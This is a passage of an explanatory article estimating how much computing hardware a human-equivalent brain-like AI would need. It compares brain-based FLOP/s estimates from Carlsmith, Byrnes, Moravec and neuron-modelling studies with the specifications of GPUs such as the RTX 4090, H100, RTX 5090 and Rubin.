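# How much computing hardware would it take to run one human-equivalent brain-like AI?

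## What does it mean to run one human-equivalent copy, and what must the hardware supply?

A brain-like AI would be a program that learns and thinks using algorithms similar to the human brain's but runs on ordinary computer chips. Nobody has built one, so researchers can't measure how much hardware a trained copy needs to run. They estimate it instead, usually by comparison with the brain. The usual unit is FLOP/s, or floating point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) per second.

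Estimates of the hardware needed differ widely. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card from 2022, could run a human-level AI at human speed. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in a 2008 study of brain emulation, estimated that simulating the brain at the level of individual nerve impulses would take 10^18 (a billion billion) floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's H100, the graphics processor (GPU) that people commonly use as a unit for counting data-centre hardware, does about 6.7 × 10^13 ordinary operations per second. The simulation would therefore take some 15,000 H100s at full speed, and tens of thousands at the speeds real programs tend to reach.

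Part of this gap comes from disagreement about the brain, but probably more of it comes from Byrnes answering a different question from Sandberg and Bostrom.

### Three budgets

One possible measure is the *minimum*, the least computation that could do a human's cognitive work by any method. It is very hard to estimate because the brain is the only working example, and it may not be an efficient one. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when you know of only one similar bridge. If that bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need fewer, and the count doesn't show how many. Some guesses about the minimum are very low. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, would not be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were enough.

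The *brain-like budget* is the computation sufficient to do the work using the brain's algorithms, once somebody has understood them and rewritten them to suit a chip. This is the budget that a brain-like AI would have to meet, and the one Byrnes had in mind.

The *emulation budget* is the computing needed to simulate the brain's cells. The program tracks what every neuron does (and, at finer levels of detail, what happens inside it), and thinking is a by-product of the simulation. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 10^18 is an emulation budget.

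Byrnes uses multiplication on a laptop to show how far the emulation budget can exceed the brain-like one. The laptop's processor can multiply two numbers directly in a few clock cycles. It can also get the same product by simulating a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, but this is orders of magnitude slower because the simulation has to track thousands of interacting parts. Byrnes also gives the real example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to reproduce it perfectly had trouble matching its speed on a 3 gigahertz PC, whose clock was a thousand times faster. In the 1990s, less exact emulators with patches for particular games had already run the same games well enough on 25 megahertz PCs.

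Based on the calculator analogy, Byrnes divides the computation needed to simulate neurons by perhaps 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for the number. The examples show that simulating a device's components can take far more computation than reproducing its function, but they don't establish how large the difference is for the brain. In both examples, someone already knew what the calculator or the console was for. Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists mostly don't know what high-level task a given circuit performs, except in the circuits nearest the senses and muscles, which makes it hard to say which simplifications are safe.

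Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, but he was addressing a slightly different question. He used the brain as evidence for a budget big enough to do everything the brain can do, and he did not require the program to resemble a brain. He also declined to call any figure the brain's "equivalent", partly because someone has to decide how similar is similar enough. The brain-like budget depends on the same decision. It falls towards the minimum if matching the brain's outputs is enough, and rises to the emulation budget if the program must also match the chemistry, so it is better to expect a range than a single number.

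The minimum and the brain-like budget might also be close. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, expected the brain to perform at least some tasks with nearly maximal efficiency while using most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate the claim, but if it is right, clever programming is less able to do the full range of human work with less computation than the brain uses.

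Carlsmith's bar for "human-equivalent" is the set of cognitive tasks that a generic human brain can perform, often within a time limit, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour, or reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week. The time limits matter because FLOP/s is a rate, and a program with unlimited time could use a much slower chip. He excludes the body's contributions and sets aside whether the program would be conscious. Byrnes sets a higher bar, which is the ability to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. But he also allows engineers about three years to improve the program after the method becomes widely known, so his 75% is not a forecast about the first such AI. The higher bar may require less extra hardware than one would think. Carlsmith cites a finding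 that normal human brains vary up to twofold in size, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Running, training and learning on the job

All three budgets are for running an already trained AI. Training is separate, and in current machine learning it takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

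Byrnes estimates that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. He contrasts this with the analyst Holden Karnofsky's figure for AI, where the same ratio of training to one year of work is several hundred million, and says he has no great explanation for the difference. Whichever ratio holds for brain-like AI, the number of copies a given stock of chips can support after training depends only on the hardware each copy needs to run.

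A brain-like copy, however, would keep training while it ran. Companies that serve language models usually freeze the model's weights (the stored numbers that hold what it has learned) before putting it to work, but the strengths of a brain's connections keep changing with use. The computing budget for running a copy that worked the same way would have to cover learning as well as thinking. The copy would also write to its memory as well as read from it. Two copies that started out identical would develop different weights, which would make it harder for them to share one stored set.

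An engineer could save hardware by freezing a brain-like AI, but the AI might lose a good deal of its ability. Byrnes thinks humans most clearly outdo AI at figuring out tasks they do not already know how to do. A frozen copy would need some other way to do this.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain's main signalling cells are neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that sends them. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, called a *spike*, down the axon to its many endings. Each ending meets another cell at a *synapse*. There the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the receiving neuron's voltage up or down, making it more or less likely to fire. Modellers often summarise the size of this push as one number, the *synaptic weight*.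 Changes in these weights are a large part of how the brain learns.

Carlsmith cites 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion, and about as many non-neuronal cells. Synapses are harder to count, and he uses a range of 10^14 to 10^15. Byrnes prefers the bottom of that range because the large pyramidal cells of the cortex have thousands of synapses each, while many other neurons have fewer.

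The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Most estimates of its computation start from the number of spikes passing through synapses each second, which is the number of synapses multiplied by the *firing rate*, the average number of spikes a neuron sends per second. Carlsmith uses a firing rate of 0.1 to 1, which is lower than most earlier writers assumed. Ralph Merkle assumed 10 in 1989, and Bostrom assumed 100 in 1998.

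This sketch omits chemicals released by neurons that spread beyond a single synapse, direct electrical junctions between some cells, and glia, the non-neuronal cells that may take part in thinking. The more of these a program has to reproduce, the more hardware the emulation needs.

### What a chip supplies

Chip makers advertise speed in FLOP/s, but memory or electrical power may limit a program first. The program needs enough memory capacity, the number of bytes the chip can hold in its fast memory, and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the chip can move in and out of that memory. Carlsmith assumes throughout that everything except FLOP/s is in adequate supply, and he warns that his figures alone do not show which actual computers would be good enough. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked enough memory for his own brain simulation. Storing the synaptic weights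 would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step.

A FLOP/s figure also means little without the precision of the numbers. An FP32 number takes up 32 bits, or four bytes. FP16, FP8 and FP4 numbers take up 16, 8 and 4 bits and are coarser, so an FP4 number can have at most 16 values. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and require moving less data. NVIDIA says that on the RTX 4090's chip family, going from FP16 to FP8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput. Neurons are noisy, which gives some reason to think that a brain-like program could work with coarse numbers, but nobody has such a program to test.

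The highest advertised speeds also depend on one kind of arithmetic. Modern GPUs contain matrix units (NVIDIA calls them Tensor Cores) alongside their general-purpose arithmetic units. According to NVIDIA, a matrix unit multiplies and sums small grids of numbers in a single instruction, while older designs handled one element at a time. Most of the work in today's neural networks consists of multiplying and summing grids of numbers in this way.

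Multiplying large matrices also requires little memory traffic relative to the amount of arithmetic. Multiplying two grids of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about two billion operations on two million inputs, so the chip uses each number it fetches a thousand times. Multiplying one such grid by a single column of 1,000 numbers uses each number in the grid only once. To keep its matrix units busy at their full FP16 rate, an RTX 4090 must perform more than 300 operations for each number it fetches from memory.

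A program that closely imitated the brain would fit this pattern badly. At one spike per second, only about one neuron in a thousand fires in any millisecond. The program would either multiply by zeros nearly all the time or pick out the few active connections one by one, without much help from the matrix units. In a specification, *dense* refers to multiplication in which no numbers are skipped. Makers often quote a "sparse" rate twice as high, but it applies when half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern, and the brain's inactive neurons don't follow one.

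The table gives dense rates for four chips. The published arguments mostly use the RTX 4090 and the H100. The RTX 5090 is the leading consumer card of late 2026. *This could be your last chance to grab an RTX 5090* (Bendle, 2026) calls it the best that money can buy. *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA says the card is still in production, though supply is tight. Its successor may not arrive until 2028, according to a leak reported in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026). Rubin is NVIDIA's newest data-centre GPU, and NVIDIA announced in November 2026 that racks of 72 had shipped.

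Speeds are in TFLOP/s, or 10^12 FLOP/s.

| Chip | FP32, no matrix units | FP16, no matrix units | FP16, matrix units | FP8, matrix units | FP4, matrix units | Memory | Bandwidth | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer) | 83 | 83 | 165 | 330 | none | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 450 W |
| H100 SXM (data centre) | 67 | about 134 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | up to 700 W |
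| RTX 5090 (consumer) | 105 | 105 | 210 | 419 | 1,676 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 575 W |
| Rubin (data centre) | 130 | not listed | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | about 2,500 W, with its share of the site |

The table's figures for both consumer cards come from NVIDIA's paper on the 5090's chip family and apply when the card keeps its running sums in FP32; with FP16 sums, the FP16 and FP8 matrix rates double. For the H100's matrix units, NVIDIA printed sparse rates, which the table halves. The "about 134" is an inference. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA H100 Full Specs* shows the slower plug-in version of the H100 doing 16-bit arithmetic without matrix units at twice its FP32 rate, and the table applies the same doubling to the SXM version, which is used in servers. NVIDIA gives no wattage per Rubin GPU but fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt site, which works out to 2,500 watts each, including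 processors, networking and everything else. Rubin's listed bandwidth has already been lowered once, from the 22 TB/s in an earlier table that Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute in 10 Years* reproduced.

The choice of column can matter more than the choice of chip. The RTX 4090 is faster than the H100, a data-centre chip, at plain FP32 arithmetic, but the H100 is six times as fast as the RTX 4090 at FP16 with matrix units. Published comparisons do not all use the same column. Byrnes gives the RTX 4090's speed as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is its rate without matrix units. A brain-like program that could use them would have two to four times that speed available. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for an older NVIDIA chip, the V100, which reaches that speed only with matrix units.

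From the H100 to Rubin, plain FP32 speed roughly doubled, while FP8 matrix speed rose almost ninefold and bandwidth almost sixfold. A brain-like AI would gain from nearly all of that progress if its algorithms reduce to dense matrix multiplication, but much less if it has to track individual spikes.

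## How much computation do the brain's neurons and synapses perform?

Carlsmith tried four methods and relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates how much computation it would take to reproduce the signals that pass between the brain's cells. The chemistry inside a neuron can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the neuron sends out. A program that reproduces those signals for every neuron that matters can therefore leave out the other details of what happens inside it.

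His budget consists of standard signalling, learning, and every other kind of signal in the brain. Standard signalling covers the effect of a spike on the neuron that receives it and the calculation of when each neuron fires.

### The main calculation

The core of the estimate is a multiplication of three numbers.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
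| Spikes through synapses per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per spike through synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The synapse count is uncertain because synapses start to decay shortly after death and are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them. The range in the table matches the one in a textbook by Eric Kandel and colleagues, which is the number of neurons multiplied by an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates the total at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14.

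The top of the textbook range, 10^15 synapses, looks too high. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are granule cells, which have comparatively few synapses each. If the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum averaged 10,000 synapses, they would have 1.7 × 10^14 in total, close to the AI Impacts figure. They would need to average almost 60,000 each to reach 10^15.

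Carlsmith gives most weight to energy use when estimating the firing rate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use a lot of energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many the cortex's energy supply can support. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron. When he chose assumptions that all tended to understate the energy used by a spike, he got 0.94. A rate of 1.8 would require more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

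Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, and several of the experts Carlsmith consulted used 1 to 10 spikes per second. But electrodes may mainly detect the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings could miss them. Lennie's figure is for the cortex only, and some cells elsewhere, such as the cerebellum's large Purkinje cells, are much more active. A brain-wide average of 10 spikes per second would still require Lennie's energy calculation to be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

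Energy also links the first two rows of the table. Carlsmith notes that the brain may not have enough energy to support both 10,000 synapses per neuron and the higher firing rates. If so, the combination of 10^15 synapses and one spike per second is less likely than either number alone.

The third factor, the number of FLOP needed each time a spike passes through a synapse, is the hardest to test. One FLOP is enough if a spike moves the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by a fixed amount, since the program only has to add the synaptic weight to a running total. The addition need not be very precise. Estimates of the information held in a synapse's strength range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough.

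Real synapses are more complicated. The channels that a spike opens in the receiving cell take time to close, so the spike's effect varies over time. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce that variation. Synapses are also unreliable: depending on the synapse, the chance that a spike releases any transmitter can be below 10% or above 90%. A program can imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP is not based on a measurement; it covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves a margin for anything else that might matter.

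### Firing, learning and other signals

Calculating when neurons fire may take about as much computation as simulating synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A program has to update a synapse only when a spike arrives, which happens once every 1 to 10 seconds, but it may have to update each neuron every millisecond.

The cost then depends on the neuron model. Carlsmith scales three of them up to 10^11 neurons:

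- The simplest is the rule used in many artificial neural networks, which passes on the sum of the inputs if it is positive and otherwise gives zero. At one FLOP every 10 milliseconds, the whole brain needs 10^13 FLOP/s.
- Eugene Izhikevich's model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
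- The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of ions through channels in the cell's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

He considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models have predicted real spikes fairly well. In one test, researchers injected a randomly varying current into cells in a dish. A simple model that adds up its input and fires when the total reaches a moving threshold predicted 60% of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main type of large neuron in the cortex) and 82% of those of an interneuron (a cell that connects to others nearby). These results are encouraging, but the current was injected into the cell body, so it bypassed the dendrites, where much of the disputed computation may take place.

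The estimate for learning ranges from under 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The simplest rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the usual method for training artificial networks, adds a backward pass that takes about as much computation as the forward pass, roughly doubling the total. A more elaborate model by Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps keep new memories from overwriting old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this model takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single number per synapse.

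Many of the physical changes involved in learning are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. This suggests that learning takes less computation than signalling, but doesn't prove it, because a synapse could do a lot of calculation before each rare change. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, which would take more computation because they far outnumber its synapses.

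Carlsmith's last category is a collection of other signals. He doubts that any of them would add much to the bill:

- *Glia* are about as numerous as neurons. One estimate gives a non-neuronal cell about 3% of the energy of a neuron, which would be odd if glia did most of the computing. Even at the same cost per cell as neurons, they would less than double the budget.
- *Neuromodulators* are chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of cells. They matter a great deal to behaviour, but many spread slowly and reach many cells at once, so a program has fewer separate messages to calculate. Releasing one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of large signalling molecule, can take several hundred spikes.
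- *Gap junctions* are direct electrical connections between cells. They are fast and precise, and a program might have to update them every millisecond. At that rate they would dominate the cost unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith has no count to settle this and relies on neuroscientists treating them as minor.

The argument is good for glia, reasonable for neuromodulators, and weak for gap junctions, where it relies on what researchers happen to pay attention to.

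The three main estimates, for synapses, firing and learning, add up to about 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17, since a factor of three matters little in a range this wide. The three estimates do not confirm one another. He started from one FLOP for each spike through a synapse, saw that a 100-fold margin would cover many of the complications, and says that his low and high figures are neither principled nor fully independent.

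### "Enough" and "needed"

Drawing on all four of his methods, Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance. This assumes that somebody has found the right software, which he warns could be very difficult. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%.

Both statements are about how much computation is enough. Requiring more than 10^21 FLOP/s means that 10^21 is not enough. He is therefore over 90% confident that 10^21 would be enough, and over 50% confident that 10^15 would be. Neither statement implies that a program needs 10^15, so someone could accept both and still believe that 10^12 would be enough.

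It is also easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than to show that it is necessary. One adequate model of the brain would show that the amount it uses is enough, even if the model were inefficient. Showing that this amount is necessary would require ruling out every program that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Neuroscience can supply evidence that an amount is enough, but little evidence that it is necessary.

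### The case for less

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes uses Carlsmith's method with lower numbers. He assumes 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and at most one FLOP per spike, which multiply to at most 10^13 FLOP/s. He then allows for ten times as many spikes and calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

His synapse count is fairly well supported. He traces the figure of 10^15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram and to a calculation that rounded up several quantities. The cerebellum's share of the neurons supports his count, though AI Impacts would put it two or three times higher. His firing rate is close to Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second. He also argues that the average firing rate should be lower when taken over synapses than over neurons, because the fast-firing interneurons are small and have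 fewer synapses.

The allowance of one FLOP or fewer has weaker support. Byrnes cites a paper in which the synapses and dendrites of a pyramidal cell do little more than combine ANDs and ORs, simple logical operations that take far less computation than a floating-point addition. But he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things too. Dividing by a further factor of about 100, which he bases on the calculator analogy but does not explain, would bring the total down to between 10^11 and 10^12.

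*Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (Lynn, 2025) provides better support for a simple model of the neuron. It modelled recorded activity from several brain regions and species using how a neuron's activity depended on each input separately, with no assumptions about combinations of inputs. These models explained most of the variability in activity. They are mathematically the same as a standard artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. We would expect this result if one addition per spike captured most of what a synapse does. The unexplained variability could be noise or something the brain uses.

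Carlsmith gives two reasons why even the low end of his range could be too high. The first is that neurons duplicate each other's work. A 2017 paper reports that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can vary along only about ten independent dimensions. If groups of neurons jointly represent a few quantities because single cells are unreliable, a program on a reliable chip could store those quantities directly. He says he would investigate this redundancy first if he had more time.

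The other is that his method gives far too high an estimate when applied to a computer chip. NVIDIA's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Synapses are not transistors, and the method may not overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. But the example shows that counting parts can give a badly wrong answer when nobody knows what the parts are for.

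### Computation within dendrites

The strongest argument for a higher figure is that dendrites do more than carry signals to the cell body. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can trigger a local spike there, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites produced 5 to 10 times as many spikes as cell bodies.

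Dario Amodei, who was advising the funder behind Carlsmith's report, argued that the shape of the dendrites limits how much computation their non-linear steps can add. A non-linear step is one whose output is not proportional to its input, such as a threshold. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more for a final non-linear step, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, each branch needs 110 FLOP and combining them at the cell body needs another 20, for a total of 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, they can't outnumber the inputs, so the computation can rise by a factor of about 11 at most.

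This works only if the program already handles every input at every time step. Carlsmith's main estimate counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each input fires once per second, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives about one spike per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP to process. Updating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond at 10 FLOP each would take 1,000 FLOP. For 10^11 neurons, that comes to 10^17 FLOP/s, a large increase that just reaches the top of his range.

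A much higher number came from an attempt to measure how complicated one neuron is. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published the study in *Neuron* in 2021, and it forms the first chapter of Beniaguev's 2023 thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*. They started with a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branches and ion channels, and fed it random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time. Then they trained artificial neural networks to use the same incoming spikes to predict the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond.

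The first network that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each and took in the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, on a standard scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. By comparison, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a basic model neuron that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold.

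The team also found that most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, channels that respond both to the transmitter and to the local voltage, which makes neighbouring synapses interact. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units and 43 milliseconds of input fit equally well.

Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one cell. Running a network like this for each of 10^11 neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 20,000 times the top of his main range, and he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that this much is required.

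The figure is an upper limit on the computation needed to imitate the cell model, since a smaller network might do equally well. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) later introduced a model that matches the same kind of simulated cell with a few thousand parameters, compared with millions in the earlier networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks from these model neurons and describes how they work. Each neuron holds a set of memory values that fade at different speeds. At every time step, a small neural network combines the incoming spikes with the current memory values to calculate how to update them.

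If such a model had 5,000 parameters and used each for one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, it would need 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron. Simulating 10^11 neurons would then take 10^18 FLOP/s, about 2,000 times less than with the seven-layer network. This is probably still an overestimate, because it treats every neuron as a large pyramidal cell. Simulating only the cortex's 16 billion neurons would take 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, just above Carlsmith's range.

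A different shortcut saved less. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) started with a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus and replaced its branches with a small neural network attached to a model of the cell body. The hybrid closely matched the detailed model's voltage and ran up to 10 times faster. It still simulated the physics of the cell body, which a brain-like AI might not need to do.

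Human neurons may be harder to imitate than the rat cell. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Shapira, Aizenbud et al., 2025) reviews work on cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex. In simulations, a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes in its dendrites at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Deep networks of the same depth also imitated human cells less accurately than rat cells. The smaller model may therefore save less computation for human neurons than for the rat cell.

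A more basic objection to treating any of these figures as the amount of computation the brain performs is that a complicated system can take a lot of computation to predict without doing useful computation itself. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't do what the supercomputer does. The networks had to reproduce a cell's voltage and the timing of its spikes in response to random input, but the brain may depend on much less than that.

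As a direct test, Beniaguev's team proposed training a single pyramidal neuron to do something that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures, but Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. In his thesis, Beniaguev took the smaller step of using the trained network to work out where synapses should go for the modelled neuron to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Human dendrites may already do something similar. The review by Shapira and colleagues describes dendritic spikes that appear in response to either of two inputs but not to both together. A neuron that simply adds its inputs can't compute XOR, but XOR takes only a few operations.

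### Where the burden of proof lies

Some neuroscientists assume that biological detail matters until someone shows that it doesn't. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate the roundworm *C. elegans*, told Carlsmith that given so much uncertainty, the most conservative estimate should be the default. The worm has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. According to Larson, no model yet captures even half of what its nervous system does.

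Erik De Schutter, who models neurons in detail, argued that evolution works by adding complexity and that the complexity is there for good reasons. Eric Jonas thought that modeling a neuron with active dendrites could conceivably require 10 to 100,000 times as much computation as modeling one that simply adds up its inputs. Anthony Zador, by contrast, thought that models about as simple as one that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold would be adequate.

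The difficulty of simulating the worm is a good reason to distrust claims about which details matter. It is weaker evidence that a brain-like AI would need a lot of hardware, because a shortage of FLOP/s does not seem to be the obstacle. Researchers can't measure everything the worm's neurons do, and a faster computer wouldn't supply the missing measurements. Carlsmith also warns that the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample and probably leaned towards lower estimates.

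### Which factor matters most

The table starts from Byrnes's low figures of 10^14 synapses, 0.1 spikes per second and 1 FLOP per spike, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Total FLOP/s | Times higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^13 | 1 |
| 10^15 synapses | 10^14 | 10 |
| 1 spike per second | 10^14 | 10 |
| 100 FLOP per spike | 10^15 | 100 |
| 1 FLOP per synapse every millisecond, spike or no spike | 10^17 | 10,000 |
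| A 5,000-parameter model for each neuron | 10^18 | 100,000 |
| A seven-layer network for each neuron | 2 × 10^21 | 200 million |

Among the factors in the original multiplication, the FLOP per spike affects the result most. Changing the method, as the last three rows do, affects it far more. If nothing happens at a synapse between spikes, updating every synapse each millisecond is wasteful, and there is little biological reason to require it. A program might still do it to use a chip's matrix units.

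A perfect count of synapses and spikes would therefore reduce the uncertainty by at most a factor of 100. The choice of neuron model can change the estimate by a factor of millions, and the right choice depends on how much of a neuron's behaviour the brain uses. On present evidence, the seven-layer network is a poor guide to this choice, since a model with a few thousand parameters can perform the same task. Dendrites could still plausibly raise the total to 10^17 or 10^18 FLOP/s, at least 1,000 times Byrnes's upper bound.

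## Do other ways of measuring the brain give the same figure?

Counting spikes through synapses gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but the result depends on a guess about how much arithmetic each spike requires. Carlsmith also tried methods that avoid this guess. He scaled up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already perform, and he estimated how much computing the brain's energy supply could support. He more briefly considered comparing how quickly brains and computers move information.

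### Scaling up from one part

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a convenient starting point because neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other circuit. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, assumed that each fibre reports on one patch of the image and signals an edge or a movement there. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. That gives:

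1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times the retina's:

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second

Moravec's figure is in instructions per second, and an instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Katja Grace (2015) used a rule of thumb based on real computers to convert his figure to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is near the bottom of the range from counting spikes.

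Moravec's total works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at once without tracking each one, so it estimates the brain-like budget, or perhaps something lower, rather than the emulation budget.

Scaling from the retina to the whole brain is uncertain. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the mid-1980s he scaled the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues have different structures and constraints, and preferred to count neurons. The volume ratio is also uncertain, since Rahul Sarpeshkar's measurements give the retina a volume of 0.4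 cubic centimetres, which would make the brain only about 4,000 times larger. Carlsmith also tried scaling by mass, synapses and energy use. Depending on the ratio, Moravec's 10^9 becomes anything from 10^12 to 10^15.

The figure for the retina itself may be too low, because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash is missing, adapts to changes in brightness, and suppresses vision during rapid eye movements.

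Neural networks that predict the retina's spikes give much higher figures. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one in 2019 that uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the output of a single cell. Many cells could share most of that computation, so a network predicting 2,500 cells would need about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 for the retina's million output cells. A 2017 network by Batty and colleagues implies about 10^14 for the whole retina. Scaling these two retina figures to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

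For the same tissue, the networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed. Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised if the tasks Moravec left out explained the whole gap. Part of it more likely arises because predicting exact spikes is harder than finding edges. He points out that an image classifier can sort colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 categories, ten times a second, using about 10^10 FLOP/s. The 2019 network uses twice as much on a black-and-white patch of 50 by 50 pixels. The higher figures are closer to estimates of the computation needed to emulate the retina, and nobody has shown that even emulation needs networks that large.

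The retina may not be a fair sample of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, and it has fewer connections and less feedback. A brain-like AI has to learn as it works, so the difference in learning could matter a lot. Moravec argued that scaling up from the retina might instead overestimate the brain's computation, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. Several retina experts told Carlsmith that scaling up from it was reasonable.

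### From vision, speech and hearing

The visual cortex, which handles sight, is more like the tissue people think with. To scale up from it, Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

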